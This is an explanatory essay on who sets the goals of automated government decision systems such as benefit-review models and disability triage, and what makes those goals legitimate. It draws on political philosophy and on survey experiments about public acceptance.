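# Who sets the goals of automated economic decision systems, and what makes those goals legitimate

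## What an automated economic decision system is

An automated economic decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about public money, such as who qualifies for a benefit, whose claim officials investigate, how much home care the state funds, and how much pensions rise next year. Some of these systems only apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others use a statistical model that a computer derived from past records, a technique called machine learning.

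Before software, governments left such decisions to bureaucracies. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reject the common picture of a machine replacing one person's judgement. Benefit offices work through written rules, stated reasons and appeals, which protect people against arbitrary decisions. The chapter distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be inconsistent, so that two people in the same position get different answers. Or the scheme behind it can lack a good reason, even if officials apply it evenly, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software greatly reduces inconsistency, but whether its decisions rest on good reasons depends on what it automates.

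### Three forms of automation

In the simplest automated decision systems, programmers translate rules that people have already settled into code. Spain's BOSCO program, as Wisner Glusko (2025) describes it, checks whether an applicant meets the requirements for a discounted electricity tariff. This task doesn't require machine learning. Programmers can still end up making policy, because statutes are vaguer than code and a programmer may fill a gap in the rule with his own judgement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that he has then taken over the authority to define the policy. Fixed fields also shut out facts that nobody foresaw. In one American system for allocating carers, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a client because the client was an amputee. Code also contains ordinary mistakes. In 2019, the Spanish transparency group Civio found that errors in BOSCO kept eligible people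 from getting the aid (Civio, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*). Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code only in September 2025. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) introduces an English translation of the judgment.

Where officials have relied on experience rather than a written rule, a model can learn to imitate their past decisions. Texas marks written answers in its state school tests this way. The Texas Education Agency told The Austin Chronicle that it trains its scoring engines on 3,000 essays that people had already marked. According to the agency, an engine scores each answer first, and human scorers then mark at least a quarter of the answers as a running check. If an engine departs too far from the human marks, the agency pauses it, reprograms it and rescores the affected answers. The engines are tested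 by their agreement with people, so success can mean only that they mark as people do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model of this kind inherits every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency.

The remaining form predicts an outcome instead of following a rule or copying a habit. Someone picks an outcome that appears in the records, the computer works out which facts about people best predict it, and decisions follow the predictions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used such a model to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The county's files don't show maltreatment directly, so the model predicts a stand-in, which Wang and colleagues describe as placement in foster care or multiple referrals within two years.

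Both the textbook and the paper call this predictive optimisation. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a system must use machine learning, predict a future outcome for an individual, and use that prediction to inform a decision about that individual. In their example, a college that admits everyone with a certain test score and one extracurricular activity is applying a coded rule. If it trains a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, it is imitating their judgement. If it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and selects those likely to do well, it is practising predictive optimisation. Ranking high schools by their pupils' expected results does not meet the definition, because the college is no longer making predictions about individual applicants. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use a broader definition that includes forecasts of which areas the police should patrol. The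 narrower definition suits benefits better, since every benefits decision is about a particular person.

Predictive optimisation changes what policymakers argue about. A committee writing rules by hand argues about criteria, such as whether income should count for more than the number of children, while one using prediction argues mainly about which outcome to target and then derives the weights from data. An advantage of this approach is that it makes the goal explicit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's study of American housing authorities, which found that the authorities put veterans ahead of households heavily burdened by rent and rarely explained why. Choosing an explicit target would have forced them to state their goal. The drawback is that need, desert and every other consideration must fit into one predicted outcome or be left out. Wang and colleagues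 add that the method appears to take politics out of policymaking although human choices remain throughout, and they would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developers justify it.

### From the statute to the letter

Suppose a country pays a rent allowance to 200,000 households and wants software to choose which awards to check. The example is invented, but the order of the choices is typical.

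The legislature first passes a statute establishing the allowance so that people on low incomes can afford a decent home. The statute requires the agency to pay each household the amount due and allows it to review any award. These are all value judgements about whom the public should help and how generously, and members of parliament make them in an open vote.

The statute doesn't say what the reviews are for, so the minister chooses an objective, the goal that the system should serve. Here, the objective is that every household receives the correct amount. This is also a value judgement, though a less obvious one, because the minister has, without a vote, put accuracy ahead of other goals, such as finding families who qualify but never apply.

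The agency's managers can't measure the objective directly, so they choose a metric, the number they will use to judge whether the system meets the objective. They choose money recovered per review, because the finance ministry asks for it and the accounts already contain it. The minister's objective treated overpayments and underpayments alike, but under this metric an overpaid household adds to the total and an underpaid one adds nothing. Some decisions about the metric are technical, such as how to book a debt that a family repays over three years. But the managers have also made a value judgment, without noticing, by leaving out underpayments.

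A contractor is hired to build the model, and one of its modellers needs a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. This variable has one entry for each past case in the training data, unlike the metric, which is used to judge the whole programme at the end of the year. The modeller picks "overpayment above 500 euros found" from the files of 30,000 old reviews. Comparing algorithms, handling missing entries and testing the model on cases held back from training are technical work. Setting the threshold at 500 euros and grouping honest mistakes with fraud are value judgements about which errors are worth pursuing.

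The column also omits households that nobody checked, because it records only what earlier caseworkers found in the files they chose to open. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target really copy human judgement, and this model does so at least partly. It is also a slightly awkward fit for the definition of predictive optimisation, because an award is already right or wrong today and only the caseworker's finding lies in the future.

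The finished model gives each household a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a review would find such an overpayment. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the agency treats the household differently. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the agency acts if R(x) > t, where R(x) is the risk of a person with characteristics x and t is the threshold.

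They describe two ways to set the threshold t. One is to base it on the budget. The agency has 60 caseworkers who can each complete 100 reviews a year, so it can review 6,000 households, or 3 per cent of the total. The operations manager sorts the scores, finds that the top 6,000 are above 0.25, and sets the threshold there.

The other source is an explicit weighing of the two possible errors. Let M be the harm of missing an overpayment and N the harm of putting a correctly paid household through a review. If the probability of an overpayment is p, leaving the household alone carries an expected harm of p × M, and reviewing it carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × N. A review is worthwhile when p × M is the larger, which works out as

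p > N / (M + N).

The right-hand side equals 0.25 only when M is three times N. Defending the agency's line on its merits therefore means accepting that one missed overpayment is as bad as three needless reviews. That may be true, but the operations manager based the line on staffing, and nobody asked claimants how bad a needless review is for them. If the scores are accurate, about three in four of the households just above the line have been receiving the right amount.

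The origins of real thresholds can be just as unclear. Many American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime before trial. A widely circulated table converts these scores into recommendations, but Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how its cut-offs were chosen.

A household with a score of 0.31 gets a letter asking for six months of bank statements within 14 days and warning that payments will stop if nothing arrives. An agency lawyer drafted the template, and the 14-day deadline reflects a value judgement about who should bear the burden of the agency's doubt. A caseworker reads the reply and decides whether the award was right. She also judges whether a hospital stay excuses a late reply, and she may be able to override the system, which means replacing its result in an individual case. Caseworkers can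 matter more than the model. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool recommending employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

A gentler version of the same chain exists in the United States. Congress defined disability, for adults, as the inability to do substantial paid work because of a medical condition that can be expected to end in death or to last at least a year. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has used a predictive model nationwide since February 2008 to pick out applications that are highly likely to succeed, so that staff can deal with them early, according to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. The agency itself chose what share of applications the model should pick out, a figure that cannot be derived from the statutory definition. *Quick Disability Determination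 Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the agency set a target of 3.8 per cent of cases for fiscal year 2009 and raised it in steps to a permanent 6.5 per cent for 2015.

The number seems to have served its purpose reasonably well. An adjudicator still decides each flagged case by the ordinary standard, and Koudou and Dely put the median wait for these cases in 2015–2020 at 13 or 14 days, against 83 to 100 days for other cases. The flags find gravely ill people. Among adults who applied in 2015 and won their claims, 32.1 per cent of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, against 4.5 per cent of the rest. But the agency still chooses the number, and its choice determines which applicants typically wait two weeks rather than three months.

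### Individuals and whole budgets

The rent allowance and the disability model both classify individuals. Other rules steer a whole budget or economy. For example, a law may raise every pension each January by the rate of inflation, or cut spending once the deficit passes a set limit. These rules are self-applying, meaning that their formula takes effect without a new political decision, and they do not single anyone out. They need no risk score or caseworker, and usually no target variable, but they still have an objective and a metric. A pensioner who thinks the inflation index understates her costs cannot fix that by sending in bank statements, because she would have to challenge the formula itself through a parliament or a court.

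A badly placed threshold harms the households on the wrong side of it, and some of them will complain. The effect of a badly chosen index is spread across everyone's payments in small amounts, so years may pass before anyone calculates the total loss.

The budget connects the two kinds of decision. In the invented country, the number of caseworkers determined the threshold, so whoever set the staffing budget also decided how many households would get the letter. Liu and colleagues make the related point that a government using prediction to ration something might advance its policy goal more by increasing the supply than by improving how it ranks people.

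In both kinds, someone chose a goal and someone, often a different person, chose the numbers. Usually a public body also gave its approval. That leaves three questions. Does approval by a legislature or regulator validate the objective, or merely permit the system to run? Who in practice sets the metric, the target variable and the threshold, and by what right? And what oversight does such a system need, when a manager can decide, by counting desks, which 6,000 families have to prove their innocence?

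## What approval can and cannot establish about an objective

Suppose a tenant in the invented country complains that the review system looks for overpayments and ignores families who receive too little. The minister answers that the system is valid because parliament passed the statute and he set the objective under it. No one can judge this answer until the minister says which of four things he means by "valid".

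Calling an objective legitimate may mean that it complies with the law in force, including constitutional and human rights law. Judges can settle this by reading the statute and asking whether the minister stayed within his powers. They may also require more than correct results. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient, and names legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review as the principles behind administrative law.

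Someone who calls an approved objective legitimate may mean that it is binding, so people ought to follow it even if they think it is a mistake. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low still has a reason to obey it, and that reason comes from the authority that set the limit rather than from the limit's merits. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) calls such reasons "content-independent".

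He may mean that the objective is morally right, in that it is worth pursuing and its burdens fall on people who can fairly bear them. Or he may mean that the system measures the objective correctly, which the rent-allowance system did not do.

An objective can be morally right, lawfully adopted or precisely measurable without being all three. A charity's plan to track down families who never apply for benefits may be right, but it binds nobody because nobody with the power to impose it has adopted it. Parliament can lawfully pass a cruel cut to those benefits, and software can precisely measure progress toward a foolish goal.

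### The argument from approval

Spelled out in full, the minister's answer has four premises:

1. A body entitled to decide approved the system.
2. In approving the system, that body approved the system's objective.
3. An objective that such a body has approved is right, or at least binding.
4. The system's metric measures that objective.

If all four premises are true, the system pursues a valid objective. Premise 4 is needed because software acts on numbers, so an approved goal doesn't help a tenant if the numbers measure something else.

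Premises 1 and 2 depend on what legislators and regulators examine when they approve a system, and premise 4 depends on how well a number can represent a goal. Premise 3 is a claim in moral philosophy, and the clearest way to test it is to accept the minister's other premises. I therefore assume that the voters elected parliament fairly, that the bill states the objective in plain words, and that the software measures it exactly.

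The minister could conclude from Premise 3 that approval makes an objective right, which would leave the tenant nothing to complain about. A much weaker conclusion is that approval only makes the objective binding. The tenant must then comply, but she may still say that parliament got it wrong, and she may be correct.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Philosophers usually treat whether a decision binds people as a question of legitimacy, which can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an authority or decision is legitimate, while normative legitimacy is a moral entitlement to exercise power over others. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) trace the perceived sense to the sociologist Max Weber and criticize writers on automated decisions for often conflating the two. Public belief can be mistaken, as it was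 about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron before their misconduct became known. Stone and Mittelstadt expect it to be even less reliable about software, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, the use of data makes those systems seem objective, and firms often keep their workings secret.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, makes the more basic objection that if belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its citizens. A state with every right to rule may also be unpopular with subjects who are deceived or selfish. Surveys can show whether people will put up with a system, and Stone and Mittelstadt value them for the pressure that public disapproval puts on those in charge. But no survey result could establish premise 3, which concerns what people ought to accept.

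Theorists differ on how much normative legitimacy includes. Simmons uses a demanding definition, on which a legitimate state has the exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. Others mean only that the state does no wrong when it coerces, and leave open whether anyone has a duty to obey. The minister could make only this weaker claim, and it may be enough for a benefit system, since much of that system's work is paying people or stopping their payments.

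### Good results do not confer a right to decide

Lazar asks three questions about any exercise of power: what ends it serves, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. For the rent allowance, the "what" question is whether correct payment is a goal worth pursuing. The "how" question is whether the reviews follow known rules, treat like cases alike, and let tenants see the evidence and contest it. The "who" question is what gives this minister the right to decide.

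He keeps the questions apart because power over other people is suspect in itself, even when good people hold it. It exposes them to wrongful interference, places someone above them, and takes away their share in running their common life. A sufficiently good end can outweigh these objections, but in his view a "moral residue" remains that only proper procedure and authority can remove.

Stone and Mittelstadt adopt Lazar's three questions and argue that legitimacy concerns only the "who" question. (Lazar applies the word to the "how" question and calls the "who" question one of proper authority, so the two papers use the term differently.) They ask the reader to imagine a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record as an investor, you care about him, and you would handle his money scrupulously. You would manage his money better than he does, but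 you still have no right to manage it.

Their next example is the apartheid government of South Africa, which was plainly illegitimate but had an overriding reason to enforce the law against murder. The good purpose made enforcing that law permissible without giving the regime any right to govern.

On these grounds, Stone and Mittelstadt criticise Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, as well as Wang and colleagues, for judging automated systems by their accuracy, fairness and goals while largely neglecting the "who" question. They concede that Wang and colleagues treat such standards as necessary but not sufficient. This matters because failing a necessary standard is enough to condemn a system. They also allow that a grant of power can come with conditions, so that an unfair use is illegitimate because it falls outside the grant.

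The example of the friend also shows that having the right to decide doesn't give someone good judgement. He has every right to put his savings into a doomed restaurant, but that right doesn't improve the restaurant's prospects. A parliament is in a worse position because the friend loses his own money, whereas most members who vote for a bad review system will never receive one of its letters.

### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

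Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a power the law has already legitimated must be legitimated again only if automation changes who holds it or what the holder can do. For example, Northpointe, which made the COMPAS risk score for American pretrial detention, gained an influence over those decisions that had belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that such cases raise a new problem, because the state was already coercing people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion is irrelevant if a new party now shares in it.

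Consent is the most familiar proposed source of legitimacy. If I agree to someone's power over me, that power becomes an extension of my own freedom. But consent counts only when it is voluntary and informed, and consent to automated systems is often neither. Many people don't know that a system is deciding about them, and few could understand how it works. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a tenant can't apply for a competing rent allowance. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they haven't freely agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate low-stakes systems at best.

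Even real consent doesn't support the strong reading of premise 3. Simmons, who defends a consent theory derived from John Locke, holds that we cannot bind ourselves by consent to immoral arrangements. On his reading of Locke, a type of state must be morally acceptable before anyone's agreement to it can count, so the agreement can't be what makes it acceptable.

Public reason is the idea, developed by John Rawls, that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens must be able to defend those essentials from shared premises, such as equal political rights, rather than from one group's religion or philosophy. The philosopher Reuben Binns has proposed extending this test to automated decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it extends that far, because reasonable people disagree about the details that such systems force someone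 to settle. Shared premises can't determine, for example, how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed overpayment. They are better suited to ruling systems out, such as one designed to deny rent support to a religious minority. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may go further when a system is so influential that it has become part of society's basic structure, or when the people in a group already agree on a great deal.

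Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On their view, the complaint is that some people decide for others, not that people are constrained, since all laws constrain. Democracy answers this complaint by giving each citizen equal influence over the decision. Millions of claimants can't vote on every setting, but they can choose representatives, judge them on published policies, and challenge what they do. Claimants don't have to become statisticians either. A legislature sets the conditions on which insurers may trade and leaves them to calculate the premiums, and Stone and Mittelstadt would divide the work on automated systems in the same way. Because real democracies never achieve equal influence, Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

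The insurance model is less clear-cut than it looks, because someone has to decide which questions are technical, and that is not a technical decision. The operations manager in the invented agency treated his threshold as a staffing matter, but it was also a value judgement.

Stone and Mittelstadt recommend democratic authorisation solely because it evens out power, and they accept that it does not guarantee fair or just results. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, put even more weight on authorisation. They argue that the legitimacy of algorithmic rule comes from a constitutional order that the governed have authorised, rather than from procedural safeguards. Yet the early modern Reformed thought they draw on also includes a right of lawful resistance, which would be pointless if authorised rulers could do no wrong.

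### If results are what count

Some philosophers don't separate the question of who may govern from the question of how good the results are. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that democratic government is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. On this view, whoever governs best may govern.

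Arneson ties the right to rule to good outcomes, but he is judging a form of government over its whole operation, so his argument doesn't help the minister. A parliament can pass his test and still adopt a terrible objective. Its approval is evidence that the objective is sound, but a year of bad results is better evidence that it isn't.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a different results-based account. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that subjecting one person's will to another's can be justified only if the authority serves the people under it. He calls this the "service conception", and the paper sets out two of its conditions. A person must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by going her own way, and on the matter in question, conforming to those reasons must count for more than deciding for herself. A tenant has good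 reason to return money that isn't hers, and an agency that knows the regulations can tell her how much. If the agency's objective leads it to demand money she doesn't owe, complying serves none of her reasons, so the demand fails the first condition and has no authority over her.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* denies that this test captures when a democratic authority is legitimate. Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that most theorists accept that real states have "authority gaps", laws that they enforce but that don't morally bind everyone they apply to. If a law's democratic origin can itself create a duty to obey, democracies have fewer of these gaps. Such a duty would directly support the "binding" half of premise 3, but it would not support the "right" half.

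Pure proceduralists, unlike pure instrumentalists, judge a procedure by qualities such as whether those affected can understand it and contribute. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher explains that they do so because they think the ideal outcome is hard to know in advance. He prefers to consider both outcomes and procedure. Looking only at outcomes could justify cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate evidence, and looking only at procedure could justify a plainly harmful decision because officials reached it respectfully. He also wonders whether anyone is a pure instrumentalist, although Arneson claims the label in his title.

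People who take part in votes think they are trying to get something right. Extreme proceduralism conflicts with this, because it holds that no standard exists apart from the procedure, so whatever a fair vote produces is right by definition. If that were true, members of parliament would have nothing to argue about before a vote, since no answer would yet be better than another, and a later repeal could never correct a mistake.

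Simmons explains why the two kinds of judgement are easily confused. In his terms, to justify a state is to show that having such a state is good, while to show that it is legitimate is to show that it has a particular moral relationship with you that gives it rights over you. A business can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without gaining a right to bill you. He contrasts this view with Kant's argument that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so each of us has a duty to live under one. Simmons thinks this argument is incomplete, because a duty to live under some state doesn't explain a duty to obey the laws of a particular state.

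Many philosophers disagree with the minister. Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, reports that contemporary liberals have implicitly or openly denied any meaningful distinction between justice and legitimacy. If they are right, an unjust objective is illegitimate no matter who voted for it, and the minister would have to defend the objective as just before he could appeal to the vote.

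### Approval that citizens can inspect

Approval also needs to be visible. Lazar compares it to consent, which makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, such as driving a neighbour's car. Approval, like consent, is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to. It is also hard to rely on or withdraw if nobody can check that it was given.

He imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables through a computer system that picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day, one of the constables orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. She cannot show that she holds the office, and neither you nor a passer-by has any reason to treat her order as more than a stranger's, so the town's attempt to give her authority has failed.

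Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those who govern them have proper authority and are using it legitimately. Officials owe explanations mainly to the public as a whole, and they can often explain how a system decides instead of explaining every decision. An objective that parliament approves in a confidential annex would fail the publicity requirement even if every member of parliament had read it.

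An agency faces a stricter version of the problem because its authority comes from parliament. Its decisions carry that authority only if they serve parliament's ends, rest on reasons that connect those ends to each case, and leave those reasons open to the claimant and others with a stake. Machine learning makes the last two conditions harder to meet. A tenant cannot tell from a score of 0.31 what fact about her rent or income would make her award wrong. Accurate scores may still serve parliament's ends rather well, so the conditions can conflict. A caseworker can make up for some of what the score lacks by checking the file and writing down her reasons.

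### A majority that ruins a minority

Suppose parliament meets all of these conditions and approves a terrible objective. It wants to cut the rent allowance by 5 per cent. The 200,000 households that receive it get an average of 300 euros a month, so the allowance costs 60 million euros a month and the cut must save 3 million. Taking 15 euros a month from every household would save enough, but the majority prefers a different objective, to save the money while affecting as few households as possible. That means stopping payments to the 5,000 households that receive 600 euros each. They are large families and disabled tenants in adapted flats, and most of them will lose their homes. Everyone in the chamber knows this, the debate is open, and the bill passes by 60 votes to 40.

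The vote did not make the objective right. If it had, a few changed votes would have been enough to make the 40 members who opposed the bill correct instead of mistaken.

It is harder to say whether the objective binds anyone. A strict proceduralist has to say it does. Arneson would judge this parliament by its record over many years, so one cruel cut might not disqualify it. Public reason helps the 5,000 only if a secure home is among the constitutional essentials, which reasonable people dispute. Equal influence gives them a better argument. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that citizens need adequate social and economic resources to take part as equals, and a family moving between hostels will find it hard to campaign or appeal. The majority, whose standing comes from fairly representing citizens as equals, has made some of them less equal. If the duty to obey rests on equality, it weakens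 as citizens become less equal, though nobody can say exactly when it ends.

It is also odd to ask whether the 5,000 must obey, because the cut requires nothing of them except that they go without. The minister needs permission to stop paying them. A majority's approval is not enough to permit serious harm when a 15-euro cut for everyone would have saved the same money.

Premise 3 is therefore only partly true. Approval never makes an objective right, but it can make one binding if the body was entitled to decide, the public can see what it decided, and the objective doesn't destroy the equal standing on which that entitlement rests. Even then, parliament's approval establishes the agency's right to act but doesn't answer the tenant's complaint about underpaid families.

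### An expert who does better

In the reverse case, an unelected economist on contract to the agency changes the objective without being asked. The system now searches as hard for underpayments as for overpayments and also finds families who qualify but never applied. A year later it makes fewer errors of both kinds, and no group is worse off. We assume here that her objective really is better than the one parliament chose.

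Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that political decisions can be better or worse and that some people know more about them than others. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he raised this objection against the economist Bryan Caplan, who was willing to give economists extra political power. Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists' expertise, and that this is enough to prevent the expertise from justifying authority over everyone.

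Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people too. He argued that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff is protecting consumers from the majority, and that if ruling because you know better is arrogant, ruling when you don't must be more arrogant. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority does boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. He maintained only that "because I know best" is not enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan responded in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a better justification than "because there are more of us".

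Caplan is right that numbers alone justify very little, as the example of the 5,000 households shows. But equal-influence theorists base their case on each person having the same say, not on numbers, and the economist gave nobody else any say. Her position is weak even if only results matter, because a policy of obeying experts works only if people can tell who the experts are. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a pluralistic society citizens often cannot tell, or would have reason to follow different experts.

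The tenants may have no complaint against her, since they are better off. But Lazar holds that unauthorised power wrongs the whole community, which has a right to settle who governs it and how. Even so, the agency need not restore the worse objective immediately. As with the law against murder, a good enough purpose can justify leaving the system running while the minister asks parliament to vote on the new objective. The merits of that objective are an excellent reason for members to approve it.

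Danaher applies the economist's case to software. He starts from an argument that Estlund described as a threat to democracy. The argument is that good outcomes make decisions legitimate and some people know better than others how to reach them, so those people should rule. If algorithms predict better than any official, the same reasoning supports algocracy, Danaher's term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He worries less about hidden data collection than about opacity, meaning that nobody may be able to follow the grounds for a decision. He doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them will work well.

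A parliament could vote to let a system of this kind choose the objective. Members would then be approving goals that they could neither read beforehand nor explain to their voters, which is hard to reconcile with Lazar's publicity requirement. They also could not call the system before a committee, as they could have called the economist. Adding a second system to check the first would not solve the problem. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that such a review lengthens the chain of authorisation, which still does not end with a person who bears responsibility.

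## What people accept as legitimate

Researchers can use opinion surveys to learn what leads people to believe that someone is entitled to decide, but not to settle who is entitled. Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers describe a decision to several groups of people, vary one detail between the groups, such as who makes the decision, and compare the answers.

### A budget drawn up by software

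Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel about the European Union's annual budget. Each person read one of three short texts. The first described the existing procedure, in which the European Commission drafts the budget, then the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate and amend it. In the second, an artificial intelligence (AI) calculates the "optimal" division of the money, the EU's Court of Auditors checks the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner receive it to sign. In the third, the AI proposes the budget and the politicians then debate and amend it. Neither text about AI explained what the budget was supposed to be optimal for.

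Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts, and the experiment measured each of them. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens have a say, so respondents rated statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process". Procedural legitimacy, which Starke and Lünich call throughput legitimacy, depends on how officials turn citizens' wishes into policy. Here respondents rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy depends on results. Respondents judged whether the process would achieve goals such as better transport links and a cleaner environment, and whether they accepted the decision. The published version of the study, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, gives these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

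| | Politicians alone | Software alone | Software proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Procedure | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| Output: achieves its goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Output: respondent accepts the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

Respondents rated politicians who worked from the software's proposal about as highly as politicians alone on every measure except input. They rated software alone lowest on every measure. The gap between the software and the politicians was widest on input, with an effect size of r = 0.25 (0 would mean no difference), and small on the other measures, at 0.11 to 0.15. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending, so the software received lower ratings for an identical budget. Starke and Lünich had expected the software to beat the politicians on results, and the mixed arrangement to beat both.

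The label "software alone" is slightly misleading, because in that text an audit body had checked the budget and it had gone to the Commission's president to sign. This is close to the formal approval that the minister relies on in premise 1, but respondents still ranked that version last. The third text added a debate among politicians who could change the numbers. No group read a version without the audit and signature, so it is unclear whether those steps helped, but they did not make up for the missing debate.

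Respondents in this experiment rated the software above the middle of the scale on achieving its goals, and not significantly below the mixed arrangement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, therefore overstates the result when it reports that respondents consistently perceived fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. The politicians scored under 2 out of 5 on giving citizens a say. The panel was also better educated than the German public and answered in April 2019, when few of its members can have had much experience of AI.

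### What a promise of oversight is worth

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked about legitimacy more directly. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed each of them 30 short descriptions of government decisions. Respondents rated how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100. One group of 294 people rated decisions made by a computer program, and another group of 305 rated the same kinds of decisions made by people. The descriptions varied at random in what the decision was about (from potholes to parole), how often such decisions were wrong, and where the data came from. The descriptions of the program's decisions also varied in how the program was supervised.

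Respondents gave the program an average rating of −26 when they read that the organisation neither told citizens about it nor oversaw it. The average rose to −4 if the organisation told citizens that a program was deciding, and to +9 if it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Every additional ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the program's rating by about 11 points and that of human decision-makers by about 15.

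Hiring an overseer also raised acceptance about 11 points more than a notice did. One sentence about this professional had as much effect as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points, although the description didn't indicate that she had corrected a mistake or had the power to. Some respondents may have assumed that she would catch future errors. The benefit was largest where the stakes were high, at 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols, compared with a statistically insignificant 2 for potholes. An agency with a risky system can apparently gain considerable acceptance by hiring an overseer, whether or not the reviews work.

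Human decisions averaged −9, well below the supervised program. Respondents who rated the officials read nothing about supervision, so this gap is not enough to conclude that people prefer supervised software to officials.

Notices may do less to make companies' decisions seem legitimate than governments'. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of decisions by firms, found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

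### Claimants and everyone else

A decision about parole or home care affects only a small part of the public, so an average over all respondents mostly reflects the views of everyone else. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, therefore separated people on benefits from people who were not. In three studies, they asked 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for a faster decision on a welfare claim, where lower accuracy meant refusing more people who qualify.

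The first study surveyed 987 Americans, representative of the population in age, sex and ethnicity. A fifth of them were claimants. Participants read that a public servant takes eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. For each of 36 combinations of time saved and added false rejections, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). The second study repeated the exercise with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. In that version, the public servant took four weeks and the program saved at most three.

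On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved, and Britons accepted 5. The wait was eight weeks in America and four in Britain, so in both countries people accepted about 0.2 points more false rejections for each 1 per cent cut in the wait.

In all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide. The gap was modest, averaging just under 6 points out of 100 in both countries.

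But people can dislike the program more without wanting a different trade-off. A claimant might rate every option six points lower than her neighbour does and still accept the same increase in errors for each week saved. The third study, which 800 Americans took in December 2024, addresses this by removing the public servant from the options. Half the participants were claimants, and everyone chose between two AI programs 30 times. For comparison, they read that public servants take 40 working days and wrongly reject 30 per cent.

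Among participants who answered for themselves, halving the wait made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program and non-claimants 19 points more likely. Raising the false rejection rate from 30 to 33 per cent made claimants 12 points less likely to choose it and non-claimants 11 points less likely. Halving the wait therefore roughly offset a three-point rise in false rejections for claimants, and considerably more than offset it for non-claimants.

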